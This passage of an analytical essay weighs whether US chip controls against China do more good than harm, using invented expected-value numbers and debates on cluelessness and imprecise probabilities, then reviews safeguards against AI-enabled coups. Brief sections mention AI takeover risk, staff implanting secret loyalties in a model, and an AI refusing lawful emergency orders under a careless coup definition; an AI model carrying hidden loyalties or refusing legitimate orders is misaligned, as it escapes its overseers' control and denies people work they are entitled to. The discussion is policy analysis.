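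Some people are biased in the opposite direction. In 2026, 67 per cent of Americans distrusted their government to regulate AI, and 59 per cent distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Much of this distrust may be justified. But IT-Online reports that in the earlier Pew survey, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the government on AI, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. Some people in each party might well have given the opposite answer if a Democrat had been president.

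People know their own country best, which can make it look worse to them as well as more important. An American critic of US foreign policy has probably read about Iraq, and perhaps about Indonesia, where the US supported an army that helped to kill at least 500,000 people in 1965 and 1966. The same critic may know little about Chinese prisons, partly because reporters can't visit them freely. Because much more evidence of wrongdoing comes out of a country with a free press, anyone who compares countries by the number of scandals they have heard of will be unfair to the more open one.

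If habitual critics of the US would prefer a Chinese lead almost regardless of the facts, their opinion is weak evidence, just as a patriot's is. People who have just read about national bias may also overcorrect and reject a good argument for an American lead because it sounds patriotic.

### What helps

The easiest way to check a judgment for national loyalty is to swap the countries' names. If China made the best chips and banned their sale to the United States for 18 months to stay ahead in AI, an American who would call that aggression would need to explain what makes the American ban different. There may be a good reason, such as how each government treats its critics, but then the case for the ban rests on that reason, which people can examine. The test works well for single actions but badly for whole systems of government, because swapping everything about the two countries would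 also swap the differences that matter.

A related suggestion is to name people instead of countries. A forum commenter in *or block deployment when we actually really should deploy* would much rather Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis or Elon Musk had the most influence over AGI than Xi Jinping. But the commenter thinks that hoping "China" loses is imprecise and encourages hostility towards a whole people. Naming individuals is fairer to Chinese citizens, but it leaves out courts and elections, which are most of the case for an American lead.

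Neutral judges help somewhat. The French-Canadian students had a weaker double standard than the Americans, but they still had one. A judge's nationality can also cause trouble. Li argues that people in a superpower see an international body as less legitimate when someone from a rival superpower holds a key position in it. Still, asking the rival may be more useful than finding a neutral judge. Russians were better than Americans at spotting falsehoods in the American story, so a well-informed Chinese critic might notice weak points in the case for an American lead that a Canadian would miss.

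Waytz and colleagues found that paying Democrats and Republicans to be accurate changed how they judged the opposing party's motives. Without payment, people rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. When they were offered money for accurate answers, the ratings changed to 4.35 and 4.70, making love the stronger motive. They also became slightly more optimistic about a settlement. They may have thought harder, or they may have guessed which answers would earn money. Nobody can pay for accuracy about the year 3000, but people can bet on nearer questions, such as whether Beijing will start a national AGI project by 2028.

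Listing the alternatives also helps, as it did with the Allied powers. Someone who asks only whether the US or China should lead may overlook a coalition, a close race that nobody wins, or an agreement to slow down.

Setting criteria in advance makes it harder to change the standard when your own side does badly. But people can choose criteria that their side is sure to meet. An American might choose elections and a free press, a Chinese citizen might choose falling poverty and few foreign wars, and each would conclude that their own country should lead. It works better if the two agree on a list before either looks at the record, and write down what would change their minds. For example, an American could decide how much less they would trust the United States to lead if a president ignored the Supreme Court, before knowing that president's party.

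## Whether the evidence adds up to a positive or negative sign

Someone who has corrected for national loyalty still has to combine several uncertain judgments about an attempt to shift the lead. Nobody has good numbers to put into the formula for the net effect, q·a·s·d − r·v, but invented ones can help us work out which disagreements affect whether the result is positive or negative.

Suppose chip controls make an American lead 5 percentage points more likely, so *q* is 0.05. Value runs from 0 (no future at all) to 1 (the best future people could realistically reach). The value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy, *v*, is 0.3. The other four numbers are harder to settle.

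| Symbol | Best guess | Range | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.2–0.6 | How a lead in AI could become lasting control, and whose control it would be |
| s | 0.7 | 0.5–0.9 | How often powerful states change their system of government; What changes at AI companies say about trusting them |
| d | 0.1 | 0.02–0.3 | What surveys show about values in different countries; Arguments that the outcome would be similar whoever leads |
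| r | 0.001 | 0.0005–0.005 | What trying to shift the lead does to safety and the risk of war |

On the best guesses, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.0014, and the expected harm is 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003. The expected net effect is +0.0011, and the benefit is almost five times the harm.

Across the full ranges, the net effect could be negative or positive. It is −0.0014 if every number takes its least favourable value (a benefit of 0.0001 and a harm of 0.0015) and +0.0080 if every number takes its most favourable value. The benefit could be anywhere from a fifteenth of the harm to 54 times the harm.

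*d* is positive across its whole range, so the United States would produce the better future in all of these cases, but the controls could still do more harm than good.

### Which numbers decide the sign

The next table gives the range that would remain if we learned that some of the numbers exactly equal the best guesses.

| Numbers known exactly | Net effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.0014 to +0.0080 |
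| a and s | −0.0012 to +0.0041 |
| r | −0.0002 to +0.0078 |
| d | −0.0010 to +0.0026 |
| d and r | +0.0002 to +0.0024 |

*d* matters most for the size of the effect, and knowing it would narrow the range by more than half. *r* matters most for whether the effect could be negative. We would need to know both to settle whether the effect is positive or negative. The sign would still be uncertain if we instead knew exactly how likely a lead is to become permanent and whether the US will still be a democracy by then.

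Nobody would need exact figures to determine the sign. If *d* is at least 0.1 and *r* is below 1 in 600, the controls do more good than harm for every value of *a* and *s* in the first table. If *d* is at most 0.04 and *r* is at least 1 in 250, they do more harm than good.

Holding *q* at 0.05 understates the risk of the controls, which might strengthen China's chip industry. If *q* could be as low as −0.02, the worst case falls to −0.0047. A larger *d* would then make things worse, because the controls would be helping the wrong side.

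### A range instead of a number

Hilary Greaves, who distinguished complex cluelessness from simple cluelessness, considered two explanations for why people struggle to settle on a probability. The evidence may support a single probability that people find psychologically hard to commit to. Or it may not support any single probability, in which case expected value should be given as a range, called an *imprecise expected value*.

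On the second explanation, the range from −0.0014 to +0.0080 means that the controls are better than a guaranteed loss of 0.002 and worse than a guaranteed gain of 0.01. They are *incomparable* with doing nothing, which scores 0, because they are neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. The range doesn't mean that one number inside it is right and that more thought would find it.

A small improvement to one option is enough to break a tie, but it may not settle a choice between incomparable options. An extra $20 a year should decide between two jobs that are exactly equally good. It probably won't help you choose between teaching and flying planes if you can't say which is better. Suppose the chip controls turn out to have a side benefit worth 0.0005. That would break a tie, but the range becomes −0.0009 to +0.0085, which still includes zero, so the controls remain incomparable with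 doing nothing.

We can often compare two quantities when we know only their ranges. Anyone can tell that a whale weighs more than a dog without knowing either weight. Comparison becomes difficult when the ranges are so wide that reasonable estimates can favour either option.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks this happens in most decisions about how to do good. Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* relies on the *maximality rule*, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every set of probabilities that the evidence allows. Mogensen's example is a choice between a charity that hands out malaria nets and one that grants wishes to sick children. The nets surely save more lives, but saving lives also changes population, economic growth and everything that follows from them, and these effects could far outweigh the lives saved. If some reasonable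 probabilities make these effects good on balance and others make them bad, the rule doesn't rank the nets above the wishes.

If Mogensen is right about malaria nets, the case for chip controls is even weaker than the case for nets, because researchers have measured the direct effects of nets in trials but have never run a trial of an American lead in AI.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni extends the argument by adding *unawareness*. People can't conceive of some outcomes at all, and they can conceive of many others only in very rough terms. "The United States leads", for example, covers a generous federation, a corporate oligarchy and thousands of other futures, and *d* is supposed to be an average over all of them.

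He argues that to prefer one action on the ground that its total consequences are better for everyone, you need some reason to expect that an ideal version of yourself, able to weigh all those consequences, would rank it higher. You have no such reason if your understanding of the consequences is too rough, and he thinks it is too rough for every real choice. He concludes that nobody can justify preferring any action to any other on that ground. People can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

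DiGiovanni does trust intuition in ordinary life when people understand the mechanisms involved and have a record of success with similar problems. Someone eating a sandwich meets both conditions, because they know roughly what bread does to a body and have eaten thousands of sandwiches. Someone trying to improve the whole future by slowing Chinese chipmakers meets neither, because they would have to understand how superintelligent AI behaves, how permanent power changes rulers, and what happens once people settle other star systems, and nobody has ever finished a similar project and checked the result.

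The limited record contains many reversals. DiGiovanni borrows an example from Greaves and William MacAskill, who imagine people in the Middle Ages trying to improve the distant future. Those people would probably have spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would not have thought of speeding up science. Early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI may have inspired people to found the companies now racing to build it. Campaigners who tell the public how intelligent pigs are may lead people to eat chickens instead, and it takes far more chickens than pigs to produce the same amount of meat.

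He also gives the example of the contest between the US and China. People concerned about AI risk had long known that helping the US win might make the race more reckless, but the benefit seemed large enough to justify that risk. Many of them have since become less sure that an American project would be much better than a Chinese one. If the benefit is smaller, the harms they already knew about may outweigh it, so the sign can change without anyone discovering a new harm. On the best guesses above, the sign changes once *d* falls below about 0.021.

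Another of his examples is the proposal that the US government take over the leading AI projects to beat China. Many people in the field grew more supportive of it in 2024. But if China lacks the chips to beat the US anyway, a takeover might mainly make an AI-enabled coup easier.

Most of these reversals are only suspected. Nobody knows whether the early warnings about AI did more harm than good, so we can't count them as a mistake. Still, the reversals show that thoughtful people change their minds quite often about whether an action helps or harms, and sometimes can't tell even afterwards. That may support DiGiovanni's argument almost as well as a record of failure would.

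The formula covers only outcomes that somebody has thought of. A complete version would add a term, *u*, for the rest. If *u* could lie anywhere between −0.01 and +0.01, the net effect could be anywhere between about −0.01 and +0.012, even if we knew *d* and *r* exactly.

Some critics reply that unknown effects cancel out, as they do when you help someone across the road. That seems right for effects we have no information about, but DiGiovanni says his argument rests on effects about which people have vague and conflicting information. For example, we know that people tend to think of scenarios they find interesting, so the scenarios they have missed probably aren't a mirror image of the ones they know. It is still unclear why this should make *u* as wide as ±0.01 and not ±0.0001. If *u* is only ±0.0001, the research on *d* and *r* could still settle the sign.

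### Must a rational person have a best guess?

In August 2026 the EA Forum invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument for its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Will Aldred reported in *Results* (2026) that people submitted 76 essays. The judges withheld the top prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and their fellow sceptic Jesse Clifton, so their decision is weaker evidence for the argument than a neutral panel's would have been.

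A popular objection is that rational people should always have one best guess. The forum user Halstead wrote in a comment on Mogensen's paper that there are strong arguments for exact probabilities, and that however uncertain you are, your average estimate will surely differ from one problem to another.

One of those arguments involves a series of trades. Suppose a legislator finds a chip bill incomparable with no bill, whether or not the bill includes a useful clause on smuggling. She starts with the version that has the clause and swaps it for no bill, since neither is better. She then swaps no bill for the version without the clause, for the same reason. Each swap looked permissible, but she has ended up with something plainly worse than what she had. DiGiovanni answers that she can refuse the last swap without going against any of her preferences. This works, but she has to remember what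 she gave up earlier, which she wouldn't need to do if she assigned one number to each option.

Averaging over the ranges also gives a single number, but people can still disagree about how much weight each value should get. If every value in each range is equally likely, and the four numbers are independent, the chip controls have an expected value of +0.0014. But there is no evidence that a *d* of 0.28 is as likely as one of 0.04. Someone who thinks *d* is probably near 0.05 and *r* near 0.003, with *a* and *s* at their best guesses, gets −0.0002.

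The philosopher Richard Chappell raises a better objection in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026). The evidence could support a particular probability even if people have no method for finding it, just as some philosophical answers are true even though no method reliably produces them. Chappell also says that most people who don't know the sign of a policy's effect haven't reached a conclusion yet, whereas believers in cluelessness think no realistic amount of investigation would let anyone reach one.

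A commenter asked Chappell why anyone should trust him more than an imaginary "Anti-Richard" who has considered the same arguments and reached the opposite judgment. Chappell answered that you have to look at what each claims and decide which is more credible, since you could ask the same question about any belief.

Chappell's distinction is useful for chip controls. The sign is unsettled now, partly because of ordinary ignorance about *r* that research could reduce. But a right answer that nobody can identify doesn't give a legislator a reason to vote either way.

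Chappell also denies that you need to expect your ideal self to agree with you, using a case from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose you can't say whether a holiday in the Alps is better than one at the beach, even with $20 added to either. Somebody puts the two tickets into separate closed bags, so you can't tell which is where, and adds $20 to the right-hand bag. You should obviously take that bag, even though you know you'll have no preference once you see the tickets.

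Hare's case works because you have no idea which ticket is in which bag, so your ignorance affects both bags equally. But people have specific, conflicting reasons for and against chip controls. Chappell accepts that such cases are less straightforward and depend on judgment.

### What forecasters can and can't predict

International politics is very complicated too, and good forecasters predict it much better than chance. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat that 0.25 baseline by 0.13 on questions that were mostly about geopolitics. That is about as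 good as being 86 per cent sure every time and right 86 per cent of the time. In a comparison using sports, the improvement was only 0.04, equivalent to being 70 per cent sure every time and right 70 per cent of the time.

Machines may soon forecast even better. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from the same blog, describes 2026 as the year AI began to overtake the best human forecasters, and mentions a founder whose system reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months.

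DiGiovanni accepts that this should raise our confidence in intuitive estimates, but not by enough. Forecasters' questions concern familiar human behaviour and are settled within months, but their probabilities for disasters caused by AI can differ by several orders of magnitude even after long debate. To judge an action, they would have to predict the tiny difference it makes to a rare event, which is harder than predicting the event itself.

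DiGiovanni's critics reply that the difficulty of prediction is a matter of degree. Dice are easier to predict than elections, elections are easier than the far future, and nobody has said at what point prediction becomes impossible. DiGiovanni agrees that there is no sharp cutoff. Whether we can judge a change in who controls AI to be good or bad depends on how large the remaining imprecision is.

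In the formula for chip controls, forecasters could help most with *q*, which the calculation took as known. They could estimate China's computing power in 2028 with and without the ban, and find out later how well they did. They could also help with parts of *r*, such as the chance of a war over Taiwan. But the range for *r* runs from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200. To distinguish between the ends of that range using a track record alone, we would need the results of many hundreds of similar attempts, and there will be only one or two. Forecasts of *d* can never be scored, because nobody will find out how the year 3000 would have gone under the other leader.

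*The Learning Trap* (2026) tests the practical side of the dispute by simulating agents that act on exact best guesses and agents that respect incomparability. Given enough time, an agent that keeps trying unfamiliar options can learn which ones work and overtake an agent that sticks to what it knows. A reply to the essay points out that nobody knows how much time we have, and that experiments can backfire. This is a serious problem for applying the result to the AI race, because nobody can repeat the race to see which leader works out best.

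### Are the ranges arbitrary too?

If setting *d* at 0.1 is arbitrary, putting it between 0.02 and 0.3 seems just as arbitrary. DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of a range are partly arbitrary, but he defends the range as a rough summary of vague evidence, whereas a single number would be more precise than the evidence.

This defence is not enough, because under the maximality rule a great deal depends on the exact ends of the range. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), Magnus Vinding imagines a group of beings who face a lifetime of torture. You can do nothing, or take an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. The rule doesn't rank the action above doing nothing, because it is very slightly worse on one extreme estimate. If a trivial piece of evidence then removes that estimate, the rule ranks the action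 as strictly better.

Vinding prefers to treat "better" as a matter of degree. One simple measure is the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges, divided by the sum of half the width of each range. For the chip controls, the midpoint is about +0.0033 and half the width is about 0.0047, while doing nothing has a midpoint and width of zero. The controls are therefore better than doing nothing to degree 0.7, where 1 means that no estimate in the range is below zero.

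Most people would say the same if they saw a range from −0.0014 to +0.0080. But the midpoint depends entirely on the most extreme estimates, which usually have the weakest evidence. It would become negative if we allowed *r* to be as high as 3 per cent, which some people who expect a race to end in an AI takeover would find modest. It would also become negative if we capped *d* at 0.05.

DiGiovanni makes the same objection in general terms. He doesn't see why the top of the range should be further from zero than the bottom once we account for everything we are unaware of. Vinding replied that the arguments for some strategies are stronger than those against them. Clifton found a different flaw in the midpoint measure. Adding the same background events to both options can reverse how it ranks them. Vinding has shown that the maximality rule discards useful information, but he hasn't shown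 that this information favours chip controls.

The winning essay, Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), accepts ranges but argues that they still exclude options that aren't best on any reasonable set of probabilities. A $5 donation to a charity is probably one of these, because $5.01 would be better if the charity does good and $4.99 would be better if it does harm. The same reasoning may not exclude an 18-month chip ban. A longer ban would be better if bans help, and no ban would be better if they hurt, but a longer ban might also provoke China more, so 18 months could be the best length on some estimates. After a reader's objection, Thornley agreed that comparing an option with its close neighbours isn't enough to exclude it. Even with a test that worked, a legislator would know which bills to discard but not whether the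 remaining ones have a positive sign.

### Would everyday choices be impossible?

Halstead also objected that similar arguments apply to decisions about one's own interests, but said he still would not walk into the road without looking. DiGiovanni can answer this fairly easily, because pedestrians understand cars and have long experience of avoiding them.

People have eaten billions of lunches without incident, which is evidence that the factors missing from our picture of eating a sandwich are usually small. Critics ask how anyone can know that a sandwich involves fewer unimagined dangers than the far future does, since unimagined dangers are by definition the ones we haven't pictured. This would be a good objection if DiGiovanni needed certainty, but he needs only evidence of this kind.

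Extreme choices are harder for DiGiovanni to deal with. Chappell thinks it is obvious that starting a nuclear war would make the future worse in expectation, and that we should be more confident of this than of DiGiovanni's three premises together. A commenter replied that humanity might survive such a war and become more peaceful, or that if it didn't survive, aliens with better values might inherit the galaxy. These possibilities look much weaker than the reasons to expect a worse future. If a theory can't rank starting a nuclear war below leaving the world in peace, that counts heavily against the theory.

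Chappell suggests explaining such cases with the principle that actions with good visible effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. The principle supports saving lives and avoiding nuclear war. It is less useful for judging chip controls, whose visible effects are mixed. The controls probably weaken China's military and surveillance, but they also worsen relations between two nuclear powers and deprive Chinese hospitals and scientists of computing power.

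### Large shifts and small ones

Jim Buhler's short story *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) explores where clear cases become unclear. Its passengers travel from easy choices towards a country where people's beliefs about doing good are no better justified than the opposite beliefs. At the first stop, you only have to not press a button that is certain to kill everyone. At the next, you can stop a hostile superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone. Later stops involve a group of bioengineers, then an American nuclear attack on Russia, and finally ordinary work such as persuading officials to take nuclear risk seriously. Each stop adds ways for a good deed to backfire. For example, people who survive a failed attack might prepare better for the next one, so stopping the first could do harm, just as putting out every small forest fire can lead to a worse fire later.

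One passenger gets off well before the first realistic stop but can't say exactly where the border is. Buhler also quotes DiGiovanni as conceding that, with much more evidence and better models, people could plausibly compare some actions. So the dispute is about which real choices are clear enough to compare, and we can place changes of leader on a similar line. The table uses the earlier ranges for *a* and *s* and keeps *v* at 0.3.

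| Shift in the lead | q | d | r | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a known tyrant to a constitutional coalition | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.0005–0.005 | +0.0045 to +0.081 |
| From China to the US, through chip controls | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.0005–0.005 | −0.0014 to +0.0080 |
| From one AI company to a similar one | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.03 | 0.0001–0.001 | −0.0005 to +0.0003 |

Here *d* can exceed *v* because a tyrant's future could be worse than no future. The first shift is good on every estimate in its row unless the attempt adds more than about 2 per cent to the risk of catastrophe, as a war to remove a tyrant with nuclear weapons might well do.

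Describing someone as a known tyrant also makes the case easier to judge than a real one would be. A commenter on Buhler's story noted that the extinction button is a clear case only because its description includes the long-term result. If you saw a button labeled "extinction", you would have to decide whether to believe the label. Similarly, we know what rulers have done so far but not what they or their successors will do with AI in 200 years. This uncertainty matters less when judging a ruler who has already killed millions of people than when comparing two governments with mixed records.

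The size of the action doesn't affect the sign, which depends on the ratio between *q* and *r*. An engineer who changes jobs might have a thousandth of the effect of a large donation on both *q* and *r*, but the ratio stays the same.

With two similar companies, we don't know whether *d* is positive, so we still wouldn't know the sign if we removed all the added risk. The best reason to help one of them is probably that it would be more careful. Suppose its lead would make an AI takeover 10 percentage points less likely than its rival's lead would, as in the earlier example. Making that lead 2 percentage points more likely then lowers the risk by 0.002, which is worth 0.0006. This just outweighs the worst case in the table, but it wouldn't if the difference in risk were 5 percentage points.

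## How to act when the sign is unclear

Someone who can't tell whether an American lead in AI would do more good than harm can still try to make any lead less dangerous. Rules that stop people from using AI to seize power would be useful in both Washington and Beijing. Such proposals avoid the hardest comparison in the formula, between the futures that two governments would shape. But they can also backfire, and some still favour one actor.

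### Limits on whoever is in charge

Developers could train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. MacAskill recommends this in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), along with thorough testing, and security that limits what even a company's senior executives can do with its models. Armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers, and more than one branch of government could oversee its use. A president or chief executive who wanted to take over would then need many more people and systems to cooperate.

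However, an AI that obeys the law serves whoever writes the law. A Chinese model of this kind might refuse to help a general overthrow the government, but it would help the government enforce censorship. Someone must also decide what the AI counts as a coup, and a careless definition could make it refuse lawful orders in an emergency. Governments may also reject such limits, as the Pentagon did when it punished Anthropic for insisting on just two.

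### One project or several

The US government could merge all Western work on AGI into a single project, or leave it to competing companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the two.

A merger would end most of the racing between American companies, which a lead over China can't do by itself. Pooling the companies' chips might also lengthen that lead and leave more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American models, or blockading Taiwan. A government that merged the American projects to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment.

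A single project would lack the reasons competing companies have to sell their best models to the public and expose each other's misconduct. With fewer independent experts watching, its staff could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty. The effect on security is less clear. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more government help, but would be a more tempting target.

Forethought calls the overall sign of a merger's effect "very unclear" but guesses that it would probably be harmful, because a merger would concentrate so much power. That guess depends partly on its estimate that the risk from misaligned AI is under 10 per cent. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth but make a permanent dictatorship 2 percentage points more likely, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 8 per cent, the merger lowers it by only 0.8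 points and does more harm than good. If the risk is 40 per cent, the merger lowers it by 4 points and is worth doing.

Checks inside a single project might reduce the danger. The government could limit the project to basic training and safety testing, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. It could also ban the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But perhaps nothing would stop a project with so much power from ignoring these rules. Its managers could decide to stop sharing models, because a monopoly, unlike a company with rivals, doesn't have to keep selling them to survive.

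If there are several projects, the government could similarly restrain the leading one by requiring it to sell models to its rivals. These models would be trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. That would stop the leader from getting too far ahead, but it would also give thieves more places to steal a good model from. Forethought thinks the difference between well-run and badly run projects matters much more than the number of projects, so it is most enthusiastic about work that helps whether there is one project or several, such as better security and ways to prevent secret loyalties.

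### A joint project

MacAskill tentatively prefers a project run by several democracies. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he models it on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban all training of the most advanced models outside the project. The project would encrypt its models and give each founder part of them, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches in its data centres.

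The main purpose is to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence. MacAskill expects each member to insist on checks because it fears the others, and points out that few democratic leaders want to be dictators. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10 per cent chance of wanting to be one, the chance that most of them wanted to would be about 1 in 1,100.

But the US would have 52 per cent of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority, so its president could make those without persuading anyone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The voting threshold might not restrain the US, because companies could buy some of the project's shares but couldn't vote with them. If they bought all of the 23 per cent reserved for later investors, the US would hold 52 of the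 remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and would need only the other founders' agreement.

Kill switches are a stronger check, but a government could use one for a bad reason. If each of nine governments had a 1 per cent chance of doing so each year, the chance that at least one did would be about 9 per cent a year. MacAskill also doubts that the US would accept this arrangement. If the project succeeded, it might become a world government without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises this possibility for whoever builds AGI first.

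The plan also depends on the actor more than it first seems to. China could join, but not as a founder. Only members could buy the best chips, and the project would bar countries from all trade in AI if they trained large models without permission. The plan therefore includes export controls, and someone who doesn't know whether those help or harm should have similar doubts about that part. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve AI misalignment.

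### Keeping decisions reversible

MacAskill's broader aim is *viatopia*, his term for a society that isn't ideal but is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) gives the example of a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep options open. A society that is similarly unsure of its goal might want wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

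MacAskill contrasts this with designing a perfect society, which every generation has done in ways that later ones found appalling. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. That approach is easier to defend, but advanced AI could bring many huge problems at once, and people would need a way to decide which matter most.

One suggestion is to give new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat began under temporary agreements, which made other countries more willing to join, and its permanent ones took effect about nine years later. MacAskill's proposed AGI treaty would also be temporary, with a final version due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If AI produces a century of progress in a decade, a 20-year law would last through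 two centuries' worth of change. He therefore suggests that some laws could expire after a certain amount of computation.

A law's effects can outlast the law. If China builds factories in response to an 18-month chip ban, they will still be there when the ban ends. Whoever is strongest when a treaty lapses will have the most influence over the next one.

If everyone else waits, the least scrupulous actor may gain the most. Suppose the major powers agree not to claim resources in space until they have thought about how to share them. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that broke the agreement could outgrow all the others. MacAskill hopes that countries would notice cheating early and respond, which would make it less attractive. But an authority strong enough to stop any cheat would be a great concentration of power. MacAskill's conditions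 for viatopia also include institutions stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, so somebody would have to lock in some of them to keep other choices open.

### Are these signs any clearer?

Checks against coups probably have a clearer sign than chip controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they reduce the chance of a small group seizing power in the leading country from 10 to 8 per cent, and that half of such groups would gain permanent control. The checks then make permanent rule by such a group 1 percentage point less likely. If its rule would make the future worse by 0.1, on the earlier scale from 0 to 1, the benefit is 0.001. The checks would do more harm than good only if they added more than 1 in 300 to the risk of catastrophe.

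The best guesses for chip controls gave a similar limit, about 1 in 210. But the checks are much less likely to exceed it, because preventing American executives from giving an AI secret orders gives China no reason to threaten Taiwan.

A commenter on *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* asked why a coup would be worse than the alternative in expectation. The usual answer is that a lone ruler has nobody to argue or trade with. But such a ruler could also stop competition that might leave nobody conscious to enjoy the future. The usual answer still seems right, but not clearly enough to rely on the 0.1. DiGiovanni's argument about outcomes nobody has thought of applies to coups as much as to chips.

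A merger or a joint project would change who holds power, how fast rivals race and how China responds all at once, so its sign is no clearer than that of chip controls.

### One official's choice

Some people have to decide about export controls anyway. Suppose an official in Washington must decide whether to ban sales of a new AI chip to China, and the law leaves the choice to her. The table lists invented effects of a ban, compared with no ban.

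| Effect of the ban | Value |
|---|---|
| People outside China escape surveillance by exported Chinese AI | +2 |
| People in China miss out on better medicine | −3 |
| The same people in China face a higher or lower risk of war over Taiwan within ten years | −20 to +10 |
| Everyone who lives later | −1,400 to +8,000 |

Philosophers have suggested several rules for choices like this, and they disagree about what she should do.

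| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Choose anything that isn't worse than another option | Either |
| Set aside the unclear effects | No ban |
| Set aside the people whose overall prospects are unclear | Ban |
| Count only the first year | No ban |
| Count only the first ten years | No ranking |
| Follow ordinary moral duties | Probably ban |

### Anything that isn't worse

The total effect of the ban lies between −1,421 and +8,009, so neither option is better on every reasonable estimate. Under the maximality rule, the official may choose either. She could not, however, choose a second version of the ban that would have exactly the same effects but cost more to run.

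Mogensen describes the rule as permissive, and the main objection is that it is too permissive to give the official much help. If a competitor of the manufacturer bribed her to ban the chips, the long-run effects of the bribe would be unclear too, so the rule would allow her to take it.

### Setting aside what is unclear

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes *bracketing*, which means basing a choice on the effects one is not clueless about. In the table, only the effects on surveillance and medicine have a clear direction. They add up to −1, so under bracketing the official shouldn't impose the ban.

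That verdict depends on how she divides up the ban's effects before setting some aside, even though the facts stay the same. The people in China who would miss out on better medicine are the same people who would face a changed risk of war. If she considers each person's whole life, a ban is worth between −23 and +7 to them. She can't tell whether it would help or harm them overall, so she sets them aside completely. That leaves only the people who would escape surveillance, so she should impose the ban.

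Kollin and colleagues discuss several ways to divide the future into parts. Dividing it by person seems most natural, since people are the ones who benefit or suffer. But a chip ban would affect who meets whom, and so which children are born. Each child who would exist only under the ban might count in its favour, and each who would exist only without it might count against it. Regions of space and time avoid this problem because they exist with or without the ban, but we have no duty of kindness towards them.

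The rule has two versions. The simpler one leaves out everyone whose prospects are unclear and adds up the rest. The other uses the largest groups whose combined prospects are clear. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 and gives either Ben or Carol 10. The other gives Ann nothing and gives either Ben or Carol 20. Nobody has any idea whether Ben or Carol would be the one to benefit under either option. The second option always does more good in total, 20 against 11. But the simpler version favors the first option, because it leaves out Ben and Carol, neither of whom clearly gains, and counts only Ann. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the version that uses groups.

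*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the simpler version because individuals are the ones who matter morally, and Ann could complain about the second option while neither Ben nor Carol could complain about the first. This is less convincing if the three can share. They might then get 1, 5 and 5 under the first option and 2, 9 and 9 under the second, which would leave all three better off under the second.

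Both versions can also rank options in a circle. The next table uses numbers from Kollin and colleagues, with export policies in place of their unnamed options. The official has no idea how likely China is to catch up.

| Policy | People today | Later people, if China catches up | Later people, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Partial ban | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| No ban | 0 | 10 | 20 |

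She can't tell whether a full or a partial ban is better for later people, so she sets that effect aside and prefers the full ban, which is better for people today. She prefers a partial ban to no ban for the same reason. But later people are clearly better off with no ban than with a full ban, by 8 or 10, which outweighs the 2 that people today would lose. She therefore prefers no ban to a full ban, which makes her preferences circular.

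If all three policies are available, the rule Kollin and colleagues suggest for such circles allows any of them. They also show how someone who plans ahead can avoid being led around the circle to a worse result. But they admit their method may not always recommend gathering information when it should. That is a serious weakness here, because research on how much chip controls add to the risk of catastrophe might settle whether the controls do more good than harm.

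DiGiovanni, who helped develop bracketing, has also doubted that bracketing makes a choice morally urgent, since he still cares about the effects he sets aside. *Impartial Partially* replies with a case in which saving a life has an even chance of causing enormous good or enormous harm later. Hardly anyone would think these possible effects make saving the life less urgent.

### The near term

An official could ignore everything after a certain date. Kollin and colleagues say bracketing usually has much the same result, because people tend to know less about distant effects. But the two can differ, because an effect that could come soon, such as the risk of war over Taiwan, can be unclear, while a later one can be clear.

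The cut-off date is also hard to defend. If the official counts only the first year, when a war is still unlikely, the total is −1 and she should allow the sales. If she counts ten years, the total lies between −21 and +9, so she can't tell whether to allow them. A more basic objection is that suffering in year 11 matters just as much as suffering in earlier years.

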